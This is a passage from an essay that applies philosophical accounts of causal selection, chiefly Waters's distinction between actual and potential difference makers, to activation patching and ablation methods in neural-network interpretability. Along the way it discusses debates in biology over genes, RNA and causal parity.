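Earlier work on GPT-2 models had shown how much these choices matter. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding random noise to the vectors for a prompt's key words, as Meng and colleagues did when tracing facts, with replacing those words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". They then restored the normal activations of several neighbouring MLP layers at once. In GPT-2 XL, the effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 when the prompt had been altered with noise. This peak was two to five times as high as with swapped words, which produced hardly any peak.

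Noise may disrupt the network as well as remove information, and there is some evidence of this on the indirect object task. The name mover heads normally give the right name an attention weight of 0.58. After noise, they gave 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the wrong one, a split that does not occur when one name replaces another. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which normally direct the attention of the name movers, fully recovered the logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise.

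The results also depended on how the output was measured. After a swap, the probability of the right name averaged only 0.03, so restoring a head that suppresses that name could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. Measuring probability therefore revealed only one of the two negative name mover heads, while measuring the logit difference revealed both. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words and measuring the logit difference where possible.

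Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that similar choices affect the scores of whole circuits. They retested the circuit of Wang and colleagues, whose original score was 87 percent. Replacing activations with those from random prompts, instead of with averages, lowered the score. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised it, in one version to well over 100 percent. The score also depended on whether they averaged the logit differences before dividing or calculated a score for each prompt and averaged those. Suppose that the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the first method gives a score of 100 percent. The second gives 137.5 percent, the average of 75 and 200 percent.

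A tiny transformer built from a known program shows why such disagreements need not be errors. At each position, the program computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries each token's position, which the computation needs but which is the same for every prompt. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection appears unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it, so the connection appears essential. An earlier study had used zero ablation to define the correct circuit and then gave lower scores to search methods based on resampling. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, all three search methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

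They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until one specifies the ablation. In Woodward's terms, both results about the connection are true because they compare its normal value with different alternatives. A claim to have found "the circuit" for a task does not specify the alternative.

### Activations outside their normal range

Patching can put a network in an abnormal state even when it uses only real activations. Suppose that the joint values of two neurons on normal inputs fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Patching the first neuron's value from the first input into the second gives (1, 1), a combination of two normal values that is 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that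 enough patches of this kind will always produce such combinations, unless the normal values fill a box lined up with the neurons' axes. They also found abnormal activations in practice with three common methods, including sparse autoencoders.

Some of these departures are harmless, such as moving an activation along a direction that doesn't affect the next layer. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. In their example, a small network classifies an input as A if any of three units is active. Normal A inputs activate only the first or second unit, and B inputs activate none, so the third is normally silent. Adding the average difference between A and B activations to a B input makes the network classify it as A, which seems to confirm that the network normally uses this difference to tell A from B. But for one of the two kinds of B input, the classification changes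 only because the third unit switches on. When Grant and colleagues moved the altered activation to the nearest mixture of normal A activations, the effect disappeared.

The overwrite is still an intervention in this case, and its effect still runs through the component, but it doesn't show how the network classifies normal inputs. As with the overloaded spring, the effect is real but occurs when the system is outside the range in which it behaves as usual. In slides about their paper, Grant and colleagues distinguish between claiming to have found "a" pathway that does something and claiming to have found "the" pathway. A hidden pathway undermines only the second claim.

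Penalizing patches that land far from normal activations with the intended meaning partly reduced the problem. In a synthetic test, the penalty cut the distance between patched and normal activations from 0.032 to 0.007, with no loss of accuracy. It does not guarantee that no hidden pathway is active, and the paper gives no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

Another approach is to measure how much damage any disturbance of the same size would do. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, did this for image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba blocks, which pass information between positions in a different way. Mean ablation replaces a block's output with its average, which is the same as adding a vector to the output. As a control, they added the same vector with its entries shuffled. For example,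 if mean ablation adds (3, −1, 0), the control might add (0, 3, −1), which has the same length and enters the network at the same place.

On 50,000 images, removing one block from the smallest MambaVision model lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled vectors lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. The 90 percent interval for the average difference was −0.044 to +0.016 points. The control can detect a difference where there is one. In DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention, ablating a single layer lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than its control did. Removing all six attention blocks together from the small MambaVision model lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for shuffled vectors that kept the blocks' disturbances aligned with one another.

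A match with the control means that a meaningless disturbance at the same place does as much damage as ablating the block, so the damage from ablation is poor evidence that the network relies on what the block computed. The match does not show that the block's output is useless, because the shuffled vector is added to the original output, which corrupts the block's information without necessarily deleting it. Shuffling can also produce values that are especially harmful. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled vectors caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with only 1.4 for the real ablation. Kousar and Zia therefore added a second control that flips the signs of some entries but keeps their sizes. It gave similar results for the small MambaVision model.

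### Dormant pathways

Hidden pathways are especially likely to mislead researchers when they search for a direction to patch. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a direction can change the output as if the direction carried the relevant information, even if its layer normally contributes nothing.

Suppose that a layer has two neurons. The first is +1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, but nothing later reads it. The second is always 0, but later components would add twice its value to the logit difference "is" minus "are". The rest of the network contributes +1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches from a singular prompt into a plural one:

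| What the researcher patches | First neuron | Second neuron | "is" minus "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| First neuron | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second neuron | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both neurons | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| The diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

To patch a direction, we measure how far two activations extend along it and add the difference to the one being patched. The singular activation (+1, 0) extends 1/√2 along the diagonal, and the plural activation (−1, 0) extends −1/√2. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to the plural activation and gives (0, +1). The second neuron is now active, which makes "is" the network's more likely output. The diagonal correlates with number because it includes the first neuron, but patching it changes the output because it also includes the second.

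This is another case of cancelling paths. In normal runs, the activation extends equally far along the two diagonals, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and their effects on the second neuron cancel. Patching changes the position along the first diagonal and holds the position along the second fixed. The position along the first diagonal is therefore a cause of the output in Woodward's sense, but information about number does not normally reach the output through this layer.

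Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it gives the desired output. Patching a direction in one MLP layer reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7 percent, whereas patching the whole layer slightly increased it. When they kept only the part of the direction that affects later components, the reduction fell to 13.5 percent. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream reversed the model's preference on average, and still did so when they kept only the part that affects later components. MLP layers are prone to the problem because at least three quarters of the dimensions of their activations don't affect the layer's output.

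Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such effects occur but deny that they are illusions. They argue that normal activations often vary partly along directions that later components ignore, so an accurate direction may also contain an ignored part. They apply Makelov and colleagues' test to a network that copies its input x to the output through one of three hidden neurons. Patching that neuron's value from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching only the part of its direction that later components read gives 1.8, so the test seems to reject a correct direction.

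This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because the figure of 1.8 depends on using the readable part at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch along a direction by a vector of length 1, and rescaling the readable part to that length gives an output of 5. But in the two-neuron example, the readable part of the diagonal is the second neuron, and patching along it has no effect, whatever the vector's length.

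The objections to the experiments are stronger. Wu and colleagues point out that the direction in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they take as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that three components with effects of this size could together change the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may not work for others.

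The two sides disagree mainly about what a successful patch is meant to show. The patch is enough to show that changing a direction would change the output, but to show that the network normally uses that direction to carry the information, researchers also need to check what the whole component does and whether the patched activations are normal.

### Parts and causes

A more philosophical objection is that components cannot cause a network's behaviour because they are parts of what is behaving. A dancer's steps, for example, do not cause her dance, because the dance consists of them. The objection applies to a common way of thinking about the field. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, recommend studying complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by finding out how the organized activities of the parts produce the behaviour of the whole.

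Whether the objection succeeds depends on what Y is. If Y is a logit, the head can be a cause of it, because the head is part of the network but not part of the logit. The network computes the head's activation before the logit, and a researcher can overwrite the logit without changing the head. If Y is the whole process of completing the sentence, including everything the heads do, then the head's activity is a constituent of Y rather than a cause of it. Overwriting the head changes Y by changing one of its parts, not through a causal path.

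The same distinction applies inside the network. An MLP layer's activation, understood as the list of its neurons' values, includes each neuron's value. Setting a neuron to zero changes the list, but it does not cause the list to change in the way it causes a logit to change. The neuron and the layer can both be causes of the logit, but they are not separate causes, so adding their effects counts the neuron twice.

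A component can belong to the network and affect its output without being part of the mechanism for a particular behaviour. Stopping people's hearts stops them reading aloud, but the heart is not part of how they read. Similarly, a component that keeps later activations at their usual scale might be needed for choosing the right verb, and for everything else the network does, without carrying any information about whether the subject is singular.

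## Waters's distinction between potential and actual difference makers

A fire needs oxygen, and reading aloud needs a beating heart, but people seldom mention these causes when they explain either event. Philosophers call the choice of which causes to cite causal selection. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill denied that it had any "scientific ground". Every effect has many causes, and he thought no natural difference made one of them the cause and the rest mere conditions. Mill's problem is whether anything besides our interests can justify causal selection.

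*Causal selection in context* (2025) gives the example of a forest fire that starts when someone drops a burning cigarette. Calling the cigarette a trigger and the oxygen a background condition only renames the distinction between them, unless some property makes one cause a trigger and the other not.

Biologists face the same problem, since they often explain a trait by citing a gene that would produce nothing without the rest of the cell. Supporters of developmental systems theory, which treats genes as one of many resources that an organism needs to develop, objected to privileging genes in this way. *Causes that Make a Difference* (Waters 2007) interprets their objection as a version of Mill's view that all causes are on a par, which would mean that only bias can explain why biologists put genes first. (Some of these critics, including Paul Griffiths, say that their parity claim is narrower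 and concerns information.) Waters set out to show that causes differ in a way that does not depend on anyone's interests.

Waters distinguishes causes that account for differences that actually exist from causes that merely could make a difference. Ward (2023), in *Explaining Individual Differences*, illustrates the distinction with sun damage to the skin. The sun's ultraviolet output is a cause of the damage, but it is the same for everyone, so it accounts for none of the differences between people. Time in the sun, skin pigment and sunscreen use vary, and each accounts for some of those differences.

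### The two definitions

Waters defines an actual difference maker relative to a population, the set of cases in question. Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, restates his two definitions. X is *the* actual difference maker for Y in a population if and only if:

1. X causes Y, in Woodward's sense.
2. Y differs among the individuals in the population.
3. The causal relation between X and Y stays the same across the values that other variables take in the population.
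4. The variation in X fully accounts for the variation in Y.

"Fully accounts" has three parts:

- (a) Individuals with the same value of X have the same value of Y.
- (b) If an intervention gave every individual the X value that one of them already has, they would no longer differ in Y.
- (c) There is no other variable Z for which giving one or more individuals a Z value already found in the population would change Y.

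The definition of *an* actual difference maker is weaker. Conditions 1 and 2 stay the same, but the causal relation only has to hold for some of the values that other variables take in the population, and the variation in X only has to account for part of the variation in Y. So Y would change if an intervention gave one or more individuals a value of X that already occurs in the population. Ward calls this a "swapping intervention". It can have an effect only if X already varies, so a cause that is the same for every individual cannot be an actual difference maker.

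A cause in Woodward's sense that does not meet these conditions is a potential difference maker. In an invented example, each population consists of ten rooms containing dry paper, and a room catches fire if it has both a spark and oxygen.

| Population | Rooms with a spark | Rooms with oxygen | Fires | Actual difference maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rooms | 3 | 10 | 3 | The spark |
| Sealed chambers, all with a spark | 10 | 4 | 4 | Oxygen |
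| Sealed chambers, only some with a spark | 5 | 5 | 2 | Both, partially |

In the ordinary rooms, every room with a spark burns and no other room does, as (a) requires. Adding a spark to every room, or removing it from every room, would eliminate the differences, as (b) requires. The rooms all have the same oxygen level, so replacing one room's level with another's would change nothing, and oxygen does not violate (c). In the last population, some rooms with a spark burn and others do not, so the spark does not fully account for the fires. But adding a spark to a room that has only oxygen would start a fire, so the spark is still an actual difference maker, and the same is true of oxygen.

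Taken literally, part (c) is too strict. The heat a spark gives off also varies from room to room, and changing the heat would change which rooms burn, so the spark would not be *the* actual difference maker even in ordinary rooms. To give the intended result, part (c) has to exclude links in the chain from X to Y, as well as earlier causes that act only through X.

### Fruit flies, bacteria and cells that splice their RNA

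Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, summarizes one of Waters's examples, which comes from the classic experiments on eye colour in fruit flies. Many things inside a fly affect its eye colour, but only one of them, a gene with different versions (alleles), varied in the experimental population. Flies with the same allele had the same eye colour. Giving every fly the same allele would have made all their eyes the same colour, while swapping any other factor between flies would have made no difference to eye colour. The gene was therefore the actual difference maker for eye colour in those flies.

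Waters's main example is the way cells make proteins. An enzyme called RNA polymerase copies a stretch of DNA into messenger RNA (mRNA). A structure called the ribosome then reads the mRNA three bases at a time, while small molecules called transfer RNAs (tRNAs) bring the amino acid that matches each triplet. The amino acids join in that order to form a protein.

A bacterium makes many different proteins in this way. It could not make any of them without RNA polymerase, and a suitably altered polymerase would produce different mRNA. But the polymerase stays the same while the DNA sequence differs from gene to gene. Waters concludes that in bacteria DNA is the actual difference maker for the sequence of mRNA, and mRNA for the sequence of proteins. Dividing the claim into two steps also avoids the trouble with part (c), since mRNA is a link between DNA and protein.

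The cells of animals, plants and fungi cut certain sections out of the first RNA copy of a gene and join up the rest, which is called splicing. They can splice the RNA from many genes in several ways, so the same DNA can lead to different mRNAs and proteins. This violates part (a), and the molecules that control splicing also vary and affect the result. DNA is therefore only *an* actual difference maker in these cells. Waters still distinguishes it from the splicing machinery because, he argues, DNA controls the product more finely. Splicing may yield several hundred proteins from one gene, but changes to the gene's sequence could yield far more.

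Which causes are actual difference makers depends on exactly what Y is. Cells that splice their RNA also have several kinds of RNA polymerase, which Waters counts as actual difference makers. Weber objects that the kind of polymerase affects only how fast the cell makes RNA, not its sequence. If Y is the sequence, then the polymerases are not actual difference makers.

Whether a cause is an actual difference maker also depends on which individuals make up the population. Griffiths and Karola Stotz argued in 2013 that cells control which products they make mainly by combining different regulatory factors, not by altering their DNA. A person's nerve cells and liver cells, for instance, contain nearly the same DNA, so DNA accounts for very little of the difference between the proteins they make, even though differences between genes account for much of the variety among the proteins within each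 cell.

### Northcott's objection

If the answer changes with the population, and someone has to choose the population, then causal selection may depend on people's interests. Waters anticipated this objection and replied that it "conflates the identification of a cause with the specification of an effect". People's interests determine which effects they ask about, but not what caused those effects. For example, doctors chose to study the lungs, but smoking's effect on the lungs doesn't depend on that choice.

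Northcott reconstructs the argument as follows:

- P1: Once someone has specified an actual difference in a population, the facts alone determine its actual difference makers.
- P2: Specifying an actual difference in a population does no more than specify an effect.
- P3: The choice of an effect depends partly on interests, but this does not make the identification of its actual difference makers depend on them.
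- C1: The facts alone therefore determine whether a cause is an actual difference maker.
- P4: The distinction between actual difference makers and other causes often matches the ordinary distinction between causes and background conditions.
- C2: The claim that all causes are on a par is therefore often false.

Northcott accepts P1, P3 and P4, but rejects P2. In his view, choosing a population also fixes part of the cause, because it restricts the values the possible causes can take. Suppose a fly's eye colour depends both on which allele it has and on whether a certain protein is available later in its development. Both are causes in Woodward's sense. But the experimental flies all had the protein and differed only in their alleles. Choosing those flies includes the comparison between two alleles but excludes the one between having the protein and lacking it. The gene's special status therefore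 depends partly on the choice of population.

One can test this by keeping the effect the same and changing the population. Suppose two laboratories each have 50 red-eyed flies and 50 white-eyed ones. In the first, the flies differ only in their alleles. In the second, they all have the same allele, but the white-eyed flies lack the protein. The differences in eye colour are identical, yet the actual difference maker is the gene in the first laboratory and the protein in the second. Waters could answer that a difference among one set of flies is not the same effect as a difference among another. But then the description of the effect includes the population, and with it the range of values for each cause, which is what Northcott claims.

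Northcott's objection succeeds against the idea that genes or sparks have a special status regardless of what one wants to know. But whether a cause is the actual difference maker for an effect in a given population is still a matter of fact, and nobody's interests could make the gene the actual difference maker in the second laboratory. This partly answers Mill, since anyone who asks why some ordinary rooms burned and others did not has an objective reason to cite the spark.

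Bebb and Beebee raised a related worry in 2024. People say that a gardener's failure to water some plants killed them, but not that the Queen's failure did, although the plants would have survived if either had watered them. If both judgements are true, causation itself may seem to depend on our norms and interests. Woodward replies that people's interests determine which of several causal questions they ask, but that an answer to the chosen question can be objectively right or wrong. Waters's distinction is easiest to defend in the same way.

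### Can a uniform cause explain a difference?

Even within a chosen population, it may be a mistake to explain differences only by what varies. Ward's main example is a dress photograph that spread online in 2015. Some people saw the dress as blue with black lace, and others saw it as white with gold lace. People's assumptions about the lighting are an actual difference maker, because those who took the dress to be in shadow tended to see it as white and gold.

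Everyone saw the same photograph. Its colours lie mostly along the range from blue to yellow, as those of daylight do. When researchers shifted the colours out of this range, the disagreement almost disappeared, and people reported a pink or red dress with green lace. Ward concludes that the original colours help to explain why people disagreed, although they are not an actual difference maker among the people who saw that photograph.

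She also points out that a variable can pass Waters's test for partially accounting for differences even if it keeps those differences as small as possible. Suppose two rooms would be at 10 and 14 degrees without heating, and each has a heater with a low setting that adds 5 degrees and a high setting that adds 8. The colder room uses the high setting and reaches 18 degrees, while the warmer one uses the low setting and reaches 19. Using the same setting in both rooms would widen the gap from one degree to four, and exchanging the settings would widen it to seven. The heater setting is still an actual difference maker by Waters's definition, because copying one room's setting to the other would change the second room's temperature. Yet it seems wrong to say that the settings account for the gap.

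Ward proposes a different definition for such purposes. X is a cause of variation in Y if some intervention on X would reduce the variance of Y (a measure of how spread out its values are) while the distribution of variables off the path from X to Y is held fixed. The colours of the photograph meet this condition, but the heater settings do not.

However, oxygen also meets this condition, because removing it from all ten ordinary rooms would prevent every fire and so remove the variation in whether rooms burn. This suits Ward's question of why there is any variation at all. It does not help with Mill's problem, because many of the background conditions that Waters wanted to set aside would count again. Ward notes that Waters could accept uniform causes as part of an explanation and still give actual difference makers a more important place in it.

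### Proteins made where nothing varies

Weber's objection starts from cases in which there is no difference to explain, such as the making of a single protein molecule or a population in which Y is always the same. Waters's definitions do not apply to these cases, but DNA and mRNA seem to have the same role in making a protein whether or not the cell also makes other proteins. Waters had already considered what would follow if DNA and RNA never varied, and suggested that biologists might then regard them as a mere scaffold on which cells build the same protein over and over.

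Weber takes one real counterexample from Ulrich Stegmann. In the experiments that led to the decoding of the genetic code, published in 1961, Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added poly-U to a cell extract. This is an artificial RNA in which every base is uracil, so each triplet calls for the amino acid phenylalanine. The RNA did not vary in these trials, so it was not an actual difference maker, yet biologists still describe it as specifying the product. Weber adds the example of reticulocytes, the precursors of red blood cells, which make only haemoglobin. Neither their mRNA nor their genes account for any variation in the proteins they make. (This example is not quite as clean as Weber suggests, because haemoglobin contains two kinds of protein chain, which come from different genes.)

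As Weber acknowledges, Waters could reply that genes have a special role because most cells make many proteins, and that they would have none if all cells were like reticulocytes. Baxter (2019), in *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate*, gives a similar answer to the poly-U case. Waters allows populations inside or outside the laboratory, so the relevant population can be the natural one that the experiment represents, in which genes vary. It could also be all of Nirenberg and Matthaei's trials together, including those with other kinds of RNA.

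These replies work, but they require a reason for choosing one wider population over another, and the definitions do not supply one. Whenever a cause fails to vary, someone can look for a larger population in which it does. Oxygen, for example, would become an actual difference maker for fires if the population included sealed chambers. Weber still thinks something is missing, because it seems natural to describe RNA's role in the same way in the poly-U experiment as in a normal cell.

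### Biologically normal interventions

Weber instead considers what could vary, rather than what actually varies. He cannot include every possible intervention, because too many causes could then control the sequence of a protein. As Weber notes in *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity*, changing after every step which amino acid each tRNA carries could produce any protein from any mRNA, even from poly-U. If all such interventions counted, tRNA would determine a protein's sequence as much as DNA does.

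To exclude such cases, Weber borrows an idea from Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe. A student who fails a test after a night of drinking could think of many ways in which she might not have failed. She might have stayed sober, or a lion might have eaten the teacher. Only the thought about drinking is worth her attention, because it could help her to do better next time. Weber thinks that biologists similarly consider only some of the possible changes to a cell. He calls them biologically normal interventions, which are interventions in Woodward's sense that meet two further conditions:

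1. A natural process, such as a mutation or an error in copying DNA, could also bring about the change.
2. The organism or other biological entity in question could survive it.

Biologists then select causes in three steps. First, they list everything that affects the sequence of a protein, including DNA, mRNA, splicing agents, polymerases and tRNAs. Second, they keep only the causes that a biologically normal intervention could change in the relevant way. This rules out tRNA, because a tRNA that carries the wrong amino acid would corrupt proteins throughout the cell and kill it. Third, they choose the causes that control the sequence most finely, which leaves DNA and mRNA. Because the selection depends on possible changes, the result is the same for a reticulocyte as for any other cell.

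A cell would survive if someone replaced only the tRNA molecules that help to build one particular protein, and removed the replacements before they did any harm. Weber excludes this intervention because no natural process would do it. Mutations that kill the organism are harder for him to handle, because they are natural and common but fail the second condition. He supposes that something else takes over the lost function, and argues that this is still much closer to normal life than constantly rewriting the genetic code. That may be true, but it makes normality a matter of degree, and his conditions include no cutoff for what counts as normal enough.

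Weber's proposal also depends on interests. He justifies it by saying that biologists want to explain how living things stay alive, reproduce and evolve. A biologist with a different aim might reasonably consider other interventions.

Baxter argues that many biologists do have other aims. In 2000, Peter Schultz's laboratory reported engineered tRNAs that insert artificial amino acids into proteins. A cell normally stops building a protein when it reaches certain triplets in the mRNA. The engineered tRNAs add an artificial amino acid at a stop triplet instead, and they work in living bacteria, yeast and mammalian cells. Researchers can select which artificial amino acid a protein contains by selecting the tRNA. Waters and Weber had both used changes to tRNA as their main example of something biologists do not care about.

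Baxter makes a similar point about green fluorescent protein, which researchers attach to other proteins to make them visible. The protein comes from marine animals, but researchers have altered its gene to produce other colours. They explain why one sample glows cyan and another yellow by citing differences in the gene that may never have arisen naturally. Weber had suggested treating two amino acid changes in a protein as within the normal range, but Baxter notes that the altered versions often contain more.

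Baxter holds that biologists value causes that give fine control over living processes, whether nature or a laboratory provides that control. Which causes qualify depends on the research programme. This is a serious problem for Weber, whose conditions would exclude causes that working biologists cite. It is less of a problem for Waters's definitions, because in an experiment that compares several engineered tRNAs, the tRNAs vary and affect the product, so they are actual difference makers. The example does refute Waters's further claim that biologists typically care only about relationships that hold under actual conditions, because Schultz's group worked for years on tRNAs that nobody had yet made.

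### Disabling a gene

Biologists often study a gene by disabling it and seeing what goes wrong. In *When Causal Specificity Is Too Much of a Good Thing*, Baxter argues that neither Waters's distinction nor fine control explains why biologists single out genes in these loss-of-function studies. Fine control is irrelevant when the experimenter compares a working gene with a disabled one. She also argues that Waters's account cannot distinguish the difference makers that researchers find illuminating from those they do not.

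If a researcher disables a gene in half of a group of mice and those mice grow poorly, the gene is an actual difference maker for growth in that group. The same would be true if the researcher withheld water from half of the mice, or disabled a gene that every cell needs to function well. Experimenters create the variation they study, so almost any cause can become an actual difference maker in an experimental population. Waters's definitions do not address whether the result is informative about growth in particular.

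Not all of these studies use an on-off comparison. *Causal selection in context* distinguishes between a knockout, which stops a gene's expression altogether, and a knockdown, which reduces it by a controlled amount. A knockdown can show whether a trait changes gradually as expression falls or only once it passes some threshold. Both methods are common in genetics, so biologists evidently look for more than one kind of control.

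### Choosing among several actual difference makers

*Causal selection in context* also tests Waters's account on traits that are many steps removed from DNA. People with phenylketonuria (PKU) have mutations in a gene needed to break down phenylalanine, which is present in food and can cause them severe cognitive impairment and organ damage. The severity of their symptoms varies finely with how much phenylalanine they eat, but is not closely related to which mutation they have. Diet and the gene are both actual difference makers for severity. PKU is a standard example of a genetic disease, even though diet provides the finer control and doctors treat PKU mainly by restricting the diet.

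In other cases, biologists select a cause that has nothing to do with genes. Nancy Schoeppner and Rick Relyea exposed wood frog tadpoles to gradually increasing numbers of predators, and found correspondingly gradual changes in the tadpoles' bodies. The density of predators was an actual difference maker with fine control over body size. In Huntington's disease, by contrast, the paper describes the cause as genetic but not finely graded, since a person either has the mutation or does not. (This is too simple, because people with longer versions of the mutation tend to develop the disease earlier.)

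Waters can explain part of the PKU case. Nearly everyone eats phenylalanine, so in the general population the gene accounts for most of the difference between people with and without symptoms. Among people who have the mutations but eat different diets, diet accounts for much more of the difference. Calling the disease genetic therefore makes sense when comparing patients with the general population. But this does not explain why biologists still call it genetic when they ask why some patients are sicker than others.

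In ordinary causal judgements, people also distinguish between causes that both vary. Lightning and dry leaves are both actual difference makers for forest fires, but people tend to blame the lightning, which is rarer. In other experiments that Woodward reviews, two factors were present and either alone would have been enough to produce the effect. In those cases, people favoured the more common factor.

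Woodward suggests that these habits can be useful. For example, someone who wants to start a fire where dry leaves are plentiful should supply a spark. Someone who wants to prevent deaths from two diseases, each fatal by itself, will usually do more good by fighting the more common one. These judgements depend on how often each cause occurs and how the causes combine, whereas Waters's definitions require only that a cause varies and that its variation has an effect. Woodward's evidence mostly concerns everyday judgements about single events, so it does not show that scientists follow the same rules.

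Lauren Ross proposed in 2019 that scientists' interests determine their aims, and that the facts then determine which causes best serve those aims. *Causal selection in context* argues that these two steps are not so separate, because scientists tend to set aims that their existing methods can achieve, and those methods work on particular kinds of cause. The success of genetics produced tools for manipulating genes, which led researchers to ask more questions whose answers involved genes. Philosophers who look for a pattern in successful explanations are therefore using a biased sample, which leaves out explanations that nobody had the tools to find.

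This argument affects what one can conclude from a collection of claims about actual difference makers, although it does not make any of those claims false. Geneticists breed laboratory flies to be as alike as possible apart from the genes under study. Genes are then very likely to be the actual difference makers in those flies, but one can infer little from this about how much of the variation among wild flies is due to genes rather than to food or temperature.

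## Sorting a network's components into actual and potential difference makers

Researchers who study networks choose pairs of prompts, such as "The manager" and "The managers", so that little varies besides the feature under study, much as geneticists do when they breed flies. Waters wrote about genes and cells, but he defined his terms using only a population of individuals, a cause X and an effect Y. His definitions therefore apply to a network once someone specifies the population, X and Y.

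### Runs as individuals

The natural individual is a run, meaning one pass of the network over one prompt. The network stays the same across runs, but each prompt produces its own activations and output. The population is the set of runs on a chosen set of prompts. X is a component's activation at a given position in the prompt, and Y is the output, such as a logit difference.

| Waters's condition | What it means for a component |
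|---|---|
| X causes Y | Some change to the activation would change the output |
| Y varies in the population | The output differs between prompts |
| The relation holds whatever values other variables take | The component affects the output in the same way on every prompt |
| X fully accounts for Y, part (a) | Prompts that give the component the same activation give the same output |
| Part (b) | Copying one run's activation into all the others makes every output the same |
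| Part (c) | Copying any other component's activation between runs changes nothing |
| X partly accounts for Y | Copying one run's activation into one or more other runs changes an output |

The last row describes patching, which applies Ward's "swapping intervention" to runs. A population of two runs allows exactly two swaps for each component, noising and denoising. Resample ablation is a swap in which the donor, the run that supplies the activation, is chosen at random.

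Zero ablation is different because the component may not take the value zero in any run. If zeroing the component changes the output, it is a cause in Woodward's sense, but it may be only a potential difference maker.

Mean ablation falls in between. A component that never varies is already at its average, so mean ablation doesn't change it, and neither does a swap. But if a component does vary, its average may be a value it never takes. For example, suppose an activation is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, and the output is its square. Every swap leaves the output at 1, while mean ablation sets the activation to 0 and the output falls to 0.

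One successful swap is enough to show that a component is an actual difference maker, but showing that it isn't one requires testing every possible swap. With 500 prompts, there are 500 × 499 = 249,500 ways to copy the component's activation from one run into another. A researcher who tests a random sample can easily miss a component that matters for only a few prompts.

In a real network, the more common problem is that nearly every component counts as a difference maker. Activations are lists of decimal numbers that differ at least slightly from prompt to prompt, and almost any change to them changes the logits a little. A yes-or-no answer is therefore not very informative, and researchers need to measure how large a difference each component makes.

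Part (a) is also too easy to satisfy. An attention head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers at each position, and two different prompts rarely give exactly the same 64. If no two runs share an activation, then no two can share an activation and differ in output, so (a) holds trivially. To make (a) a real requirement, a researcher has to group activations into kinds, such as those typical of singular subjects and those typical of plural ones, and perhaps record only which verb the network prefers.

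### A network with three parts

The network with parts A, B and C outputs 10, but outputs 0 if any part is missing. The formula y = 10 · k · a · b behaves this way. In the table below, k is 1 on every prompt, while a and b are each 0 or 1 depending on the prompt. Each number is the average size of the change in the output when a researcher either sets the component to zero or replaces its activation with the one from a random run in the same set.

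| Prompt set | Zero k | Zero a | Zero b | Swap k | Swap a | Swap b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a varies, b is always 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| b varies, a is always 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Both vary independently | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

(A component that varies is 1 on half of the prompts.) Zeroing gives the same result for all three components in every row. On a prompt where all three are 1, zeroing any of them changes the output from 10 to 0, and on the other prompts the output is already 0. On the first set, swapping a can change the output, but swapping k or b does nothing. Here a is *the* actual difference maker, because prompts with the same a have the same output and giving every run the same a makes all the outputs equal. On the third set, a and b are both actual difference makers, but neither fully accounts for the output, since a prompt with a = 1 gives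 10 or 0 depending on b.

The first two sets produce the same outputs, 10 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half, but they have different actual difference makers. They correspond to the two laboratories, where white eyes came from an allele in one laboratory's flies and from a missing protein in the other's. As Northcott argued, the choice of population partly determines which causes are available.

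Zeroing a component can also amount to swapping in its value from another run. On the first set of prompts, a is already zero in half of the runs, so zeroing it does show that it is an actual difference maker. On the same prompts, b is never zero. Both ablations give the same number, 5, so the researcher can only find out which kind of cause each component is by checking what values it normally takes.

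The component k makes no actual difference on any of these sets because, by definition, a component that does not vary makes none. If someone later found a prompt on which k is 0, that would still be true of these sets, but k would be an actual difference maker in a larger population. The connection that carries each token's position in the tiny transformer of Miller and colleagues is a potential difference maker of the same kind.

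### Massive activations

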